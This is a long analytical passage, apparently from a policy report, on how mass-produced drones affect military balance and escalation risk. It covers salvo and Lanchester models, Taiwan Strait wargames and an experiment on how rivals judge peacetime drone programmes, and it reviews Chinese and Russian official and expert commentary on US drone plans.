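In symbols, A launchers each fire α accurate weapons at B ships. Each ship can stop y weapons, and w hits disable it. The number of ships disabled is (αA − yB) ÷ w, but never less than zero or more than B.

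Suppose each of ten ships can stop 12 drones, and two hits disable a ship. If 120 drones attack, the ships stop them all. If 130 attack, ten get through and disable five ships. If 140 attack, 20 get through and disable all ten ships. But if the defenders add enough guns or cheap interceptors for each ship to stop 16 drones, the fleet can stop all 140, and the attacker needs 180 to disable every ship.

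The fleet's owner could also attack the launchers. If the 140 drones come from 14 launchers and the owner destroys two before they fire, only 120 drones arrive and every ship survives. Each side therefore gains by firing first, and this incentive is the part of Jervis's offence-defence balance that matters most in a crisis.

The equation assumes that a defence stops every drone until it reaches its limit and that the attackers spread their hits evenly. In practice, some drones get through early, and several may hit a ship that is already burning. A small warhead also does less damage. If it took ten hits to disable a ship, the 180 drones would disable only six of the ten ships instead of all of them. Even so, the equation shows why an analyst who counts a rival's drones learns little without also knowing how many the defender could stop.

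### Attacking an invasion fleet

Pettyjohn and Campbell roughly estimate what drones could do to Chinese ships crossing the Taiwan Strait. They multiply four probabilities: that a weapon works, that it gets past the defences and hits a ship, that the ship has not already been hit, and that the hit disables or sinks it. For a drone like the Shahed they use 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, so 100 drones would disable or sink two or three ships. For the Harpoon, an American antiship missile, they use 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, so adding 50 Harpoons would stop nearly eight more, for a total of about ten.

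On these figures, about six drones do as much damage as one Harpoon. At $50,000 each, they would cost about $300,000, far less than a Harpoon, so drones would be cheaper for the same damage even though only one in 40 disables a ship.

In this calculation, twice as many drones always disable twice as many ships, whereas Hughes's equation has a point at which the defence collapses. The calculation also adds the drones' results to the missiles', although Pettyjohn and Campbell argue that a mixed attack would confuse the defenders and use up their interceptors. If they are right, the estimate of ten ships may be too low. But an even chance of getting past the defences seems high for the first raid, when Chinese ships would still have all their interceptors.

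China's navy has more than 140 large warships, so disabling them all at this rate would take about 14 raids. Taiwan wouldn't have to disable all of them to stop an invasion. By one estimate, China's amphibious ships can land only about 19,000 troops in one trip, so they would have to cross the strait many times, and a ship disabled on the first crossing couldn't make the later ones.

The proposal takes its name from Admiral Paparo's statement in 2024 that he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape". Long-range drones, drone boats and underwater drones would start attacking about 80 kilometres from Taiwan. Mines and medium-range drones would slow the landing craft from about 40 kilometres out, and short-range drones and rockets would attack them over the last five kilometres and on the beach. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect Chinese jamming to make it impossible to choose particular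 targets far from shore, so the long-range weapons would attack any ship they found.

Nobody has yet shown that this would work. Pettyjohn and Campbell present it as a concept for Taiwan to test, not as the result of a wargame. They also say the camera-based guidance used in Ukraine probably wouldn't work at sea, so the drones would need small radars, which would presumably raise their price. Taiwan could make only an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, although it aimed for 180,000 a year by 2028.

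### What the Taiwan wargames found

TWZ's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames* reports that in wargames the US Air Force ran, both alone and with outside organisations, swarms of fairly cheap, networked and highly autonomous drones decided whether Taiwan could resist an invasion.

A 2020 RAND study concluded that hundreds of cheap networked drones could guide American long-range antiship missiles towards the invasion fleet, and that the United States would need this capability to win. The plan relies on missiles to sink most of the ships the drones find, so a large stock of attack drones would not be a substitute.

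CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), which describes the RAND study, is more cautious. It examines recent wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and compiles data on sales and other transfers of military drones since 1995. It then reports on a tabletop exercise, a wargame based mainly on discussion, about a US-China war over Taiwan. The exercise was meant mainly to come up with new ways of using drones, rather than to test which side would win.

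CNAS concluded that drones alone would not win the war for the United States. China was better placed to use them than the United States or Taiwan because it already had a large and varied fleet. American drones would have to fly much further than most drones in Ukraine, which would make them more expensive. CNAS suggested storing short- and medium-range drones on Taiwan before a war, but warned that the political risks might outweigh the military benefits.

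The two sets of results may be compatible. The Air Force games seem to have given players the advanced drones and working networks that the games' designers wanted to study, while CNAS asked what each side could do with the forces it had in 2024. A swarm could therefore be decisive in the Air Force games but unavailable in the CNAS one. The Air Force also uses games partly to decide what to buy, so officers who want more drones have an interest in results that favour drones.

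In CNAS's 2025 exercise, Pettyjohn and Campbell examined how China might use drones against American forces in a long war over Taiwan. American units on a Japanese island and in the Philippines struggled, according to CUAS Hub. Pettyjohn and Campbell concluded that massed Chinese drone attacks could overwhelm American forces and that the United States could lose the war unless it greatly improved its defences. But they expected China to use drones together with missiles, so the result doesn't show that drones would win by themselves.

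Pettyjohn and Campbell worked on all three CNAS studies, so the studies are better treated as one developing argument than as three independent findings. The studies are also meant as advice to governments about what to buy. A think tank that advises on defence has little reason to publish a report saying that existing defences are adequate, though that doesn't make the conclusions wrong.

None of these games covers decisive superiority in the sense that matters for MAIM. An American drone force that sank an invasion fleet would decide Taiwan's fate, but China would still have its nuclear weapons and most of its army. A Chinese force that drove the Americans from nearby bases would be a disaster for Taiwan and a serious defeat for the United States, but it would not let Beijing dictate terms to Washington. The games therefore give much more reason to fear drones as a threat within one theatre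 than as a route to general dominance.

### Does AI favour quantity?

A RAND report co-written by the political scientist Zachary Burdette examines how AI might change four military competitions: quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, centralised versus decentralised command, and attack versus defence in cyberspace. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, the MIT Security Studies Program's summary of the report, calls it a preliminary assessment.

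ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* reports the RAND team's argument that AI undermines the Pentagon's long-standing preference for small numbers of excellent weapons. Horowitz's idea of precise mass is central to this argument, because numbers are more valuable when each cheap weapon can find its target. An F-35 fighter costs about $80 million, as much as 1,600 drones at $50,000 each. But this comparison is incomplete, because a fighter can fly hundreds of missions and an attack drone flies only one.

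AI also makes quality more valuable. If the success rates that Ukrainians reported to CSIS are right, 500 drones with autonomous navigation would make at least 350 successful strikes, while 1,600 ordinary ones would make 320 at best. A rival that counted only drones would wrongly conclude that the larger force was three times as strong.

Large numbers of drones cheap enough to lose could also help the United States deter or defeat a major power with bigger forces, according to *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* by Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues at RAND (2026). China is the obvious example, but it can make more drones than the United States, so the US advantage would have to come from better software, tactics or positions. The Institute for the Study of War's *A Defense of Taiwan with Ukrainian Characteristics* adds that simple weapons can overwhelm sophisticated defences unless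 the defenders have cheap weapons too. If both sides prepare in this way, the result may look more like the stalemate in Ukraine than a victory for the side with more drones.

Wargames can't easily settle how good the software will be, because the designers have to decide that in advance. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, modified the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game to represent remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles. This is a good way to explore tactics, but if the rules are written so that an autonomous vehicle recognises its enemies, players can't learn from the game whether a real one would misidentify them.

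### When an enemy shoots down a drone

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded by bombing Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether the absence of a crew could explain the difference in Russia's response.

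He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each acting as planners at an American air operations centre. They had 30 minutes to respond to a crisis between Katunia and the American ally Dakastan, both invented countries. Katunian forces had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft flying over Dakastan, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three read that it was an MC-12 aeroplane whose crew of four had died. The scenario was otherwise identical.

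None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, while all three that lost a crew did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats, higher alert levels, fighter escorts or a show of force. Two of the teams that lost a crew also sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

Seven games are very few, but the result is unlikely to be pure chance. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the teams were going to choose strikes anyway, random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed group once in 35 times. The result could still reflect other problems, such as an unusual group of volunteers or a scenario that exaggerated the difference.

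The players' discussions help explain their choices. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still worried that doing nothing would encourage further attacks, so they looked for responses that would show resolve without killing anyone. Teams that had lost a crew talked more about punishment and accepted greater risks, but they also tried to limit casualties when choosing targets.

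Every loss of a crewed aircraft in the games killed four people, so the games could not show whether players were reacting to the deaths or to the type of aircraft. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 American military officers about a similar scenario, varying whether the aircraft had a pilot and whether the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it had a pilot, even if the pilot was rescued.

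Real events provide some evidence for the same pattern. When Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of a bombing raid, and President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board. Russia's response when Turkey shot down its jet is weaker evidence, because this was the second incident in a month and Moscow may have been losing patience.

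### Smaller crises, but perhaps more of them

Governments may take more risks with drones if losing one matters less. Drawing on wargames, survey experiments and other evidence, Lin-Greenberg argues in *The Remote Revolution* (2025) that drones make conflicts more frequent but less likely to escalate. At a university event, he described this as a moral hazard, in which protection from the worst consequences encourages risky behaviour (Boston University, *The Remote Revolution*). In another wargame, he found that players were also more willing to shoot down a rival's drones.

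The overall effect of drones on the risk of war depends on how they change both the number of crises and the chance that each one becomes a war. Suppose that without drones, two countries would have ten crises, each with a 5 per cent chance of becoming a war. The expected number of wars is 0.5. If drones cut the chance to 2 per cent but triple the number of crises, the expected number of wars rises to 0.6. If they cut the chance by the same amount but only double the number of crises, it falls to 0.4. No experiment has measured both effects well enough to say which case is more realistic.

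Lin-Greenberg's results are also weak evidence about attacks by thousands of drones, because the players were responding to the loss of a single Predator rather than to the deaths of their own people. A drone attack that sank a ship with 200 sailors aboard would probably make players as angry as a missile attack would. The results are more useful for predicting what would happen if China shot down an American scout drone near Taiwan. A state with thousands of cheap drones should find it even easier to ignore such a loss, although Lin-Greenberg warns that repeated losses could eventually provoke a stronger response.

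A separate danger is that autonomous weapons might act before anyone decides to escalate. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame about a future crisis in Asia in which several countries had such weapons. The speed of the machines led to escalation that the players had not intended. The results also suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. This fits Lin-Greenberg's findings, since an enemy that expects little retaliation for shooting down a drone is less deterred from doing so.

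Wong and colleagues recommended studying more scenarios and looking at past cases in which autonomous systems hit friendly forces or civilians. Their game does not measure how often a real crisis would go wrong in this way.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* covers fears about AI in crises beyond fast weapons, including military planners who depend on unreliable recommendations from software they don't understand, and governments that misjudge how much AI has changed the balance of power. Of all these fears, only that misjudgement could easily begin with a peacetime drone production programme.

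### Who plays, and what nobody has tested

Almost all of these games used American players or institutions. Lin-Greenberg's study, with 28 players and 158 officers, provides some evidence of how American officers would react to losing a drone, but not of whether Chinese officers would react the same way. Asking Americans to play Chinese officers would mainly reveal what Americans believe about China. Civilian leaders might also choose differently from soldiers because they have to worry about public opinion.

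Lin-Greenberg's teams had no live opponent. This let him compare them fairly, without a referee judging clashes between two sides, but the games could not show whether a Katunian team would misunderstand an American show of force and retaliate. Players also know that nobody will die if they make a mistake. A government might be more cautious in a real crisis, or much angrier after real deaths.

With AI players, researchers could run a wargame thousands of times at lower cost, changing one detail at a time. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) used AI players in a crisis game between two nuclear-armed states with a long-running border dispute. The results of such games would show how the AI systems behave, which matters if governments start taking their advice, but would not replace evidence about human leaders.

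The biggest gap is that these games start with an invasion, an attack or a crisis. Players learn what a rival's forces are doing and decide how to respond. They never have to judge from several years of budgets, production announcements and test videos whether the rival is preparing for ordinary competition, a regional war or general dominance. A government deciding whether to sabotage a programme under MAIM would have to make that judgement.

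### An experiment on peacetime production

Researchers could test this by giving people a file on an invented rival's drone programme. The file would look like the real public record, with speeches, contracts, satellite images and a few contradictory production figures. Four features of the file would vary, and each reader would see a randomly chosen version of each.

| Feature | One version | Other version |
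|---|---|---|
| Number of drones | 50,000 | 1 million |
| Range | 15 kilometres | 1,000 kilometres |
| Autonomy | A pilot flies each drone | One operator directs a swarm |
| Role of frontier AI | None | AI systems carry out much of the weapons research |

This gives 16 different programmes. Readers would first estimate how likely the rival was to have each of three aims: keeping up with other armed forces, winning in one region, or gaining decisive superiority. They would then divide a fixed defence budget among their own drones, interceptors, stronger regional bases, protection for nuclear forces, and sabotage of the rival's factories or data centres. Because the budget is fixed, spending more on nuclear protection, for example, would leave less for everything else.

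With 1,600 readers, each comparison would have 800 people on either side, and researchers could measure a difference in the share choosing sabotage to within about five percentage points. Most of the readers would have to be students, junior officers or members of the public, because researchers could not recruit 1,600 senior officials. A second stage could use 48 small teams of experienced officials and analysts. With only 24 teams on each side of a comparison, the margin of error would be nearly 30 points, so researchers could detect only very large effects, but they could also record how the teams argued.

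The experiment would need players from several countries. Serving Chinese and Russian officers probably couldn't take part or speak freely, but retired officers and academics might be able to. Including officers from countries such as India, Turkey and Vietnam would at least show whether the American results hold elsewhere. Every group should read the same file in its own language, because a phrase like "drone dominance" may sound more threatening in translation.

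If the theory of the security dilemma is right, the drones' range should change people's answers more than their number. If other governments would recognise the line Hendrycks and Khoja draw, automated weapons research should lead many more teams to choose sabotage, while a million piloted drones should not. If the number of drones alone led teams to spend heavily on protecting nuclear forces, that would be evidence against both ideas and would suggest that production announcements are more dangerous than they seem.

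Later rounds could test whether reassurance works by telling some teams that the rival had delivered only a few hundred of the promised drones, as happened with Replicator, and telling others that it had put all its launchers in fixed positions on its own coast. The researchers could then see which news, if any, persuaded teams to move money away from sabotage and nuclear protection.

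## What rivals write about each other's drones

Officers, engineers and diplomats often write about rivals' peacetime drone programmes. Wargame designers have not yet asked players to judge such a programme, so this writing is some of the best evidence of whether rivals see ordinary competition, a threat in one theatre or a bid for decisive superiority. The most revealing texts are Chinese and concern the American plans Replicator and "Hellscape". Hellscape is Admiral Paparo's idea of filling the Taiwan Strait with drones to stop an invasion.

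### Who is writing, and for whom

Chinese authors write about American drones for several audiences, and each audience rewards a different kind of exaggeration.

| Kind of text | Main readers | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry briefings | Foreign governments, Taiwan and the Chinese public | Contempt for the enemy and confidence in China |
| State television | The public | Drama |
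| Military newspapers | Officers and soldiers | Loyalty to the party line |
| Industry and technical journals | Engineers and the officials who buy weapons | Threats or successes that justify the next contract |
| Internal military journals | Officers | Fewer boasts, but caution about criticising superiors |
| Papers for the United Nations | Diplomats | General principles that rarely name a country |

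Industry journals need particularly careful reading because weapons companies own many of them. The China Maritime Studies Institute's *A New Pillar for Distant Oceans* (2025) translates an article calling for a new type of Chinese destroyer. The institute's director warns that the article may be industry advocacy, because the journal that published it belongs to a branch of China's state shipbuilding company.

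Officers can be franker with one another than a spokesman would be at a press conference. In *The U.S. Marine Corps Concept for "Stand-In Forces"*, a translation from an internal PLA journal, Yue, Wang and Li (2026) used an American plan to work out where China's own forces were most vulnerable.

Tone is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese writers believe. The remedies they propose are more useful, because a writer who fears for an invasion fleet will ask for better ship defences, while one who fears for the nuclear deterrent will ask for better-protected missiles. Admissions that embarrass the writer's own side also deserve more weight than boasts. Dates help too, since an article from 2020 can't be a reaction to Replicator, which the US announced in 2023.

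### Insults from the defence ministry

The main study of Chinese reactions is *Crossing a Hellscape* (2026), by Ian Easton, a professor at the US Naval War College. Easton dates the American military's first public use of the word "Hellscape" to August 2023, the month Hicks announced Replicator. That probably helps explain why Chinese writers often discuss the two together.

China's defence ministry responded publicly with abuse. In Easton's translation, its spokesman, Senior Colonel Wu Qian, said that Americans advocating Hellscape "should prepare to burn in hell" and called them "extremely psychotic". *PLA Unveils New Unmanned Weapons Aimed at Taiwan at the Zhuhai Airshow* (Ajirotutu, 2024) prints the Chinese words, which are a little milder. Wu said that people who clamour to turn other people's homes into hell should be ready to go there first, but he didn't mention burning. Ajirotutu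 translates the second insult as "extremely deranged" and applies it to the plan rather than to its advocates.

The phrase "other people's homes" makes Wu's complaint clearer than the insults do. He was objecting to what the United States might do around Taiwan, which Beijing regards as Chinese territory, not accusing Washington of trying to dominate the world with drones.

Other official voices dismissed the plan as weak. The PLA's leading media outlet called the United States a "paper tiger", Mao Zedong's phrase for an enemy that looks strong but isn't. It argued that the United States was neither able nor willing to defend Taiwan, and that Taiwan's defenders would all be dead before American help arrived. Another ministry spokesman, Zhang Xiaogang, said American drones would be useless to Taiwan because the PLA had better technology, larger stocks and more factories. Du Wenlong, a former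 PLA officer and military commentator, called the plan a "placebo" for Taiwan's government. He said the United States could not build enough drones because three-quarters of the world's drone parts come from China.

Du's point about parts is serious, given how many Chinese components go into Russian and Ukrainian drones. The other claims do not fit together well. After an airshow at Zhuhai in November 2024, Chinese media said that China's new drones had made the Americans scale back Hellscape. Paparo had in fact said that drones would contribute to a defence of Taiwan rather than decide it, and Ajirotutu found no American report of a change in strategy. The Chinese media's claim also conflicts with the description of Hellscape as a placebo, since China would not have needed to deter the Americans from an ineffective plan.

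These statements fit the theatre reading best, since nearly all of them are about who would win a war over Taiwan. The main difficulty with this classification is that the speakers deny there is any threat and, taken literally, describe a competition that China is already winning. But the ministry told the planners to go to hell, which suggests that it did not really think the plan was harmless.

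### Replicator on Chinese television

Three days after Hicks's speech in August 2023, the state television programme "Defense Review" broadcast a segment whose title described Replicator as a plan against China. Hicks and Sherman recall that the producers made a hologram of Hicks and stood it beside the presenter in a virtual room overlooking the Pentagon.

Around the first anniversary of the launch, the military channel aired a half-hour programme on what it called Replicator's "conspiracy", with computer-generated graphics and a panel of analysts. The opening sequence showed the text of Hicks's speech. Hicks and Sherman also collected Chinese descriptions of Replicator from that year, including "wishful thinking" and "a fantasy".

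The speechwriters conclude that their speech hit a sensitive point in China. They may be right, but they have a reason to think their own speech mattered. A military channel also has many hours to fill, and stories about American plots appeal to viewers. The programmes are better evidence of what Chinese editors wanted viewers to believe than of what Chinese generals feared. They described China as the plan's target, which is compatible with both a theatre threat and something larger.

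### Experts who take the plan seriously

Many Chinese military experts do not share the official contempt for Replicator and Hellscape. Easton found that they respect the plans' central idea, using cheap drones in large numbers, and regard it as one of the keys to future war. Captain Christopher Sharman, who directs the institute that published Easton's work, says that senior officials and prominent commentators mock the plans, while people in the defence industry are much less dismissive.

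This doesn't mean that the officials are lying and the experts are telling the truth, since a company that makes shipborne lasers will sell more of them if the navy worries about drones. Still, some of the experts' concern must be real, because they concede that an American idea is sound when the official line is that the Americans are deluded.

Easton reports that these experts mainly propose putting laser weapons on ships, improving intelligence and electronic warfare, and attacking American supply lines. All three are ways of winning a war near Taiwan. If the experts feared decisive American superiority, one would expect them to propose protecting China's nuclear missiles or sabotaging American AI laboratories, but none of the three proposals would do either.

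Some Chinese observers think Hellscape is also a psychological and economic ploy. They think Washington wants to weaken China's will to use force against Taiwan, and to make China spend heavily on defences and react to American moves instead of making its own. They are at least partly right about the first aim, since Hicks's team hoped that announcing Replicator would deter China.

Chinese planners who suspect a ploy face a dilemma. If they build expensive defences against drones that never arrive, the ploy has worked, but if they ignore drones that do arrive, they may lose an invasion fleet. The cheapest response is to wait and see whether the Americans deliver. Replicator's slow deliveries would have encouraged them to wait, so a missed American deadline may have calmed the competition more than any reassurance from Washington.

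Easton concludes that Communist Party authorities find the plans disquieting but probably aren't convinced that they have succeeded. The first claim is harder to accept than the second because he infers the disquiet from how loudly officials protested, and Chinese spokesmen protest loudly about many things, including routine American arms sales to Taiwan. The technical writing is better evidence of concern because it is much more detailed.

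### Chinese writing on swarms before and after Replicator

Chinese specialists worried about American drones well before Hicks's speech. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025), a study for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, covers Chinese military, technical and party publications from 2019 to 2024. In 2021, writers in a journal of the PLA's National University of Defence Technology called for faster work on swarms in response to American progress, which they called a "realistic threat". Others wrote that year that China had fallen behind because it concentrated on flying large formations while the Americans had moved on to using swarms in combat.

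Such articles help explain why the security dilemma is hard to escape. The engineers cited American research as a reason for more Chinese research, and American officials later cited China's forces as a reason for Replicator. But Chinese specialists had other motives too, and would probably have worked on swarms even if the Americans had done nothing. In 2013 a Chinese air force general was already telling readers of the navy's magazine that the PLA had a duty to study drone warfare.

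Chinese authors were especially interested in Aegis, the system of radars, computers and missiles that protects American warships. A 2022 article in a Chinese weapons journal cited simulations from the US Naval Postgraduate School in which eight drones attacked an Aegis destroyer and an average of 2.8, or 35 per cent, got through, a very high rate for so small an attack. The article concluded that swarms can threaten surface ships, which would include the Chinese ships in an invasion fleet.

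The simulations were early research, so their results may not apply well to a modern destroyer. But they show how closely Chinese researchers read American publications, which Ditter notes they search for weaknesses. When an American analyst publishes a warning about the navy's vulnerability, it may persuade Congress to pay for better defences, but it may also persuade Chinese engineers to build more drones.

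By 2023 some Chinese writers sounded more confident. An article in *Weapon*, a magazine sponsored by the state-owned arms company Norinco, said that the US Navy's idea for a drone-carrying mother ship had failed because of bureaucracy and the difficulty of controlling so many aircraft. It called China's progress "quite encouraging" by comparison. Norinco sells weapons, so this confidence deserves as much suspicion as the earlier alarm.

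Chinese specialists also drew strong conclusions from other countries' wars. Writers in a journal on armoured vehicles, also sponsored by Norinco, claimed that Azerbaijan's "swarm" tactics had reversed the course of the 2020 war with Armenia, although its drones were not a swarm in the strict sense. Researchers at the PLA Navy's institute wrote that the same war showed swarms could "subvert the rules of future warfare". Calcara and his co-authors attributed Azerbaijan's success mainly to Armenia's old, badly organised air defences.

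Other Chinese authors were more cautious. A 2023 article in a publication of China's defence industry regulator listed weaknesses that the war in Ukraine had exposed, including larger drones that couldn't defend themselves and small ones that were hard to connect to existing systems. In 2024, specialists at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences wrote that uncrewed equipment was not ready to replace most soldiers. Senior Colonel Wu Minwen, a professor at the National University of Defence Technology, saw great promise in swarms of thousands but worried that an enemy might decipher the algorithms controlling them.

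Ditter's central finding is that the PLA is developing swarms for an invasion or blockade of Taiwan. In 2020 researchers at the National University of Defence Technology called landing on a defended island the most complex joint operation and expected swarms to play a "pivotal role" in it. They also admitted that Chinese research was still theoretical. In this literature, American swarms appear mostly as a danger to Chinese ships and Chinese swarms as a way of taking an island, so both fit the theatre reading.

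The best evidence that rivals see more than ordinary military competition is the language some of them use about AI. A 2020 report on the PLA's news site called the combination of drones and AI a "strategic commanding height", which implies that whoever holds it will have power over those who don't. The state-owned aircraft company AVIC also set a goal of being able to lead the world's drone industry by 2035. However, both texts are about Chinese ambitions or general trends, and neither accuses the United States of using drones to gain that kind of power, so they might alarm an American reader more than a Chinese one.

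### "Winning by quantity"

On 17 March 2026 PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's armed forces, published an article arguing that large swarms of small, cheap, mass-produced drones could win by numbers if a country kept costs down and supplied its units steadily. The article presented this as an alternative to the decades-long pursuit of peak performance, which it said had made weapons ever more expensive to develop, build and maintain. McCauley (2026) summarised the article for the US Army War College in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*.

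The authors relied on Lanchester's square law, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War. Suppose every unit on each side can fire at any enemy unit, so that each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still firing. A larger force then gains twice, because it has more weapons firing and its losses come more slowly. The result is that

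Fighting strength = effectiveness of each unit × (number of units)²

If 1,000 drones fight 500 equally good ones to the end, the larger force is four times as strong. It wins with about 866 survivors, the square root of 1,000² − 500². Each of the 500 would have to be four times as effective as its opponents to make the fight even. This favors a country with China's manufacturing capacity.

The square law is a poor fit for most of the drones in this competition, though, because it assumes that a unit keeps firing until the enemy destroys it, and a one-way attack drone can strike only once. If each drone has a 30 per cent chance of hitting, 1,000 drones make about 300 hits and 2,000 make about 600, so doubling the number doubles the damage rather than quadrupling it. Extra drones can still have a disproportionate effect when they exhaust a defence, as in Hughes's salvo equation. The square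 law better suits reusable armed drones that fight one another.

The paper accepted that morale, command and training are important and hard to measure, and it did not claim that numbers would settle everything. It argued that drones could make up for some human weaknesses because they don't get tired or frightened, but that people would still have to set the aims and deal with surprises. McCauley, a former American intelligence officer, thinks this insistence on human control could limit what the PLA gets from autonomy.

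The PLA Daily article could lead the PLA to spend less on expensive aircraft and ships and more on cheap drones. Three months later, however, ISW thought the PLA had not yet made that change, which suggests that the article was meant to persuade senior officials rather than to announce a policy.

As McCauley summarises it, the argument fits ordinary military competition, because it is about how to equip a modern army and recommends a method that Russia and Ukraine already use. The case against this classification depends on who is making the argument. When a country with the world's largest drone industry talks about winning by quantity, its neighbours, especially Taiwan, may reasonably conclude that they could never match it.

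### The charge of seeking "absolute" advantage

The Chinese phrases closest to "decisive superiority" appear in diplomatic papers about AI and arms control. For several years Chinese officials have warned against the pursuit of "absolute" military advantage. If they meant drones, Beijing might already see Replicator as the kind of bid that MAIM is meant to deter.

The wording goes back at least to December 2021, when China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, used it at a United Nations weapons review, according to SCMP, a Hong Kong newspaper. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) contains a similar phrase. The ministry's arms control director repeated the complaint more sharply at the UN three years later (Sun, 2024), and the ministry returned to AI in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International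 Peace and Security* (2025). The harshest version is in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office. A defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, then used the theme to criticise the Pentagon, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*.

| Date | Speaker or text | What others should not seek | Subject |
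|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Li Song | "Absolute military superiority" | The use of AI technologies |
| December 2021 | Position paper | "Absolute military advantage" | Military AI in general |
| October 2024 | Sun Xiaobo | "Absolute security" | One country's forces "in all domains" |
| April 2025 | Submission to the UN | "Absolute military advantage through AI" | Military AI in general |
| November 2025 | White paper | "Absolute strategic superiority" | One country's armaments, readiness and alliances |
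| March 2026 | Jiang Bin | "Absolute military dominance" | A lead in AI and other new technologies |

The accusations are about AI or military power in general, not drones. Neither of the foreign ministry's two papers on military AI mentions drones. The white paper mentions drone swarms, but much later than the accusation, in a sentence that describes how recent wars have changed and blames no particular country. The accusation appears next to complaints about American alliances, intermediate-range missiles in Asia and nuclear policy. An analysis from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) identifies the unnamed "certain country" as the United States and discusses the accusation in the context of a nuclear arms race.

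According to Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026), Jiang was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, the subject of its dispute with Anthropic. His remarks did not concern drone production either. The Chinese defence ministry's warning about dominance was therefore about frontier models, at a time when the Pentagon was also asking for tens of billions of dollars for drones.

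China is not asking other countries to give up military AI. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that the military use of AI was an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). In its papers, the foreign ministry accepts that states may strengthen their "legitimate defense capabilities" but tells them not to seek an absolute lead.

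The Chinese papers' opposition to seeking absolute military advantage is close to the line that Hendrycks and Khoja draw between ordinary arms competition and a bid for dominance. It gives their proposal some support, because Beijing has publicly distinguished the two. But the Chinese papers don't explain when an advantage becomes absolute, and they contain no threat to sabotage anyone who seeks one. The principle also suits a country that is behind in frontier AI, since following it would restrain the leader. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that a Chinese diplomat at an international summit on military AI urged all countries to "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage". Neither China nor the United States joined the summit's declaration.

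These official papers are the clearest Chinese example of the view that a rival is seeking decisive superiority, but they apply it to American AI and armaments as a whole. Officials have used much the same words since 2021, even as AI and drone production changed greatly, so they may be repeating a formula rather than expressing a new fear.

### A newspaper that connects Hellscape to hegemony

One text does connect drones to the larger charge of seeking decisive superiority. In November 2026 the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a report on the future of the US Navy that recommended a version of Hellscape. Global Times' *US think tank hypes 'China threat' in flawed bid to prop up* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, attacked the report as an expression of Washington's doctrine of "absolute security". It said the United States has never been able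 to tolerate any country that might match its power, and that Washington had moved from aircraft carriers to blockades with uncrewed systems but still wanted to be in charge.

This is the strongest evidence against seeing Hellscape as purely regional, because the author treats a plan for the Taiwan Strait as part of a worldwide policy. Short ranges or coastal launchers would not reassure Chinese leaders who shared the author's view, since they would regard any American drone force in Asia as a tool of domination.

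The commentary still expresses nothing close to a fear of decisive superiority. Its author describes a declining power trying to hold on to its position with new equipment, and mocks the state of American shipbuilding. A country in that condition is in no position to force China to accept terms. AI plays no part in the argument, and much of the commentary blames a more ordinary motive, the US Navy's wish for a larger share of the defence budget. The author's most fundamental question is what right the United States has to put forces "on other countries' doorsteps", so the complaint is again about one region.

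Global Times is also known for belligerent commentary, and it published this piece in English for foreign readers, so the piece carries less weight than a white paper. The same argument would be much more worrying if it began to appear in internal military journals with recommendations for protecting China's nuclear forces.

### Russian statements in the middle of a war

Russian officials write about Ukrainian drones while those drones are hitting Russian refineries, so their statements mix assessment with wartime propaganda. Many of these statements only give numbers. When the defence ministry reported shooting down roughly 200 Ukrainian long-range drones a day, it was clearly telling Russians that the air defences were working, but it was also admitting that the attacks were very large.

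First Deputy Prime Minister Manturov boasted of how many FPV drones Russian firms could supply, describing a production race that Russia could win. Neither he nor the defence ministry compared drones to weapons of mass destruction, as Marshal Ogarkov did with the new conventional weapons of 1984. These statements fit ordinary wartime competition, since both sides have the same weapons and Moscow's stated answer is to make more of them.

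Russia's response to the Ukrainian drone attack on its bomber bases in June 2025 is evidence against this. Its defence ministry called the attack terrorism, a word that puts it outside normal warfare. The bombers can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia's published nuclear doctrine lists attack drones among the dangers it is supposed to deter. Russian officials can therefore treat a million FPV drones at the front as normal, but not a few dozen near a strategic airfield, as Jervis's theory would predict.

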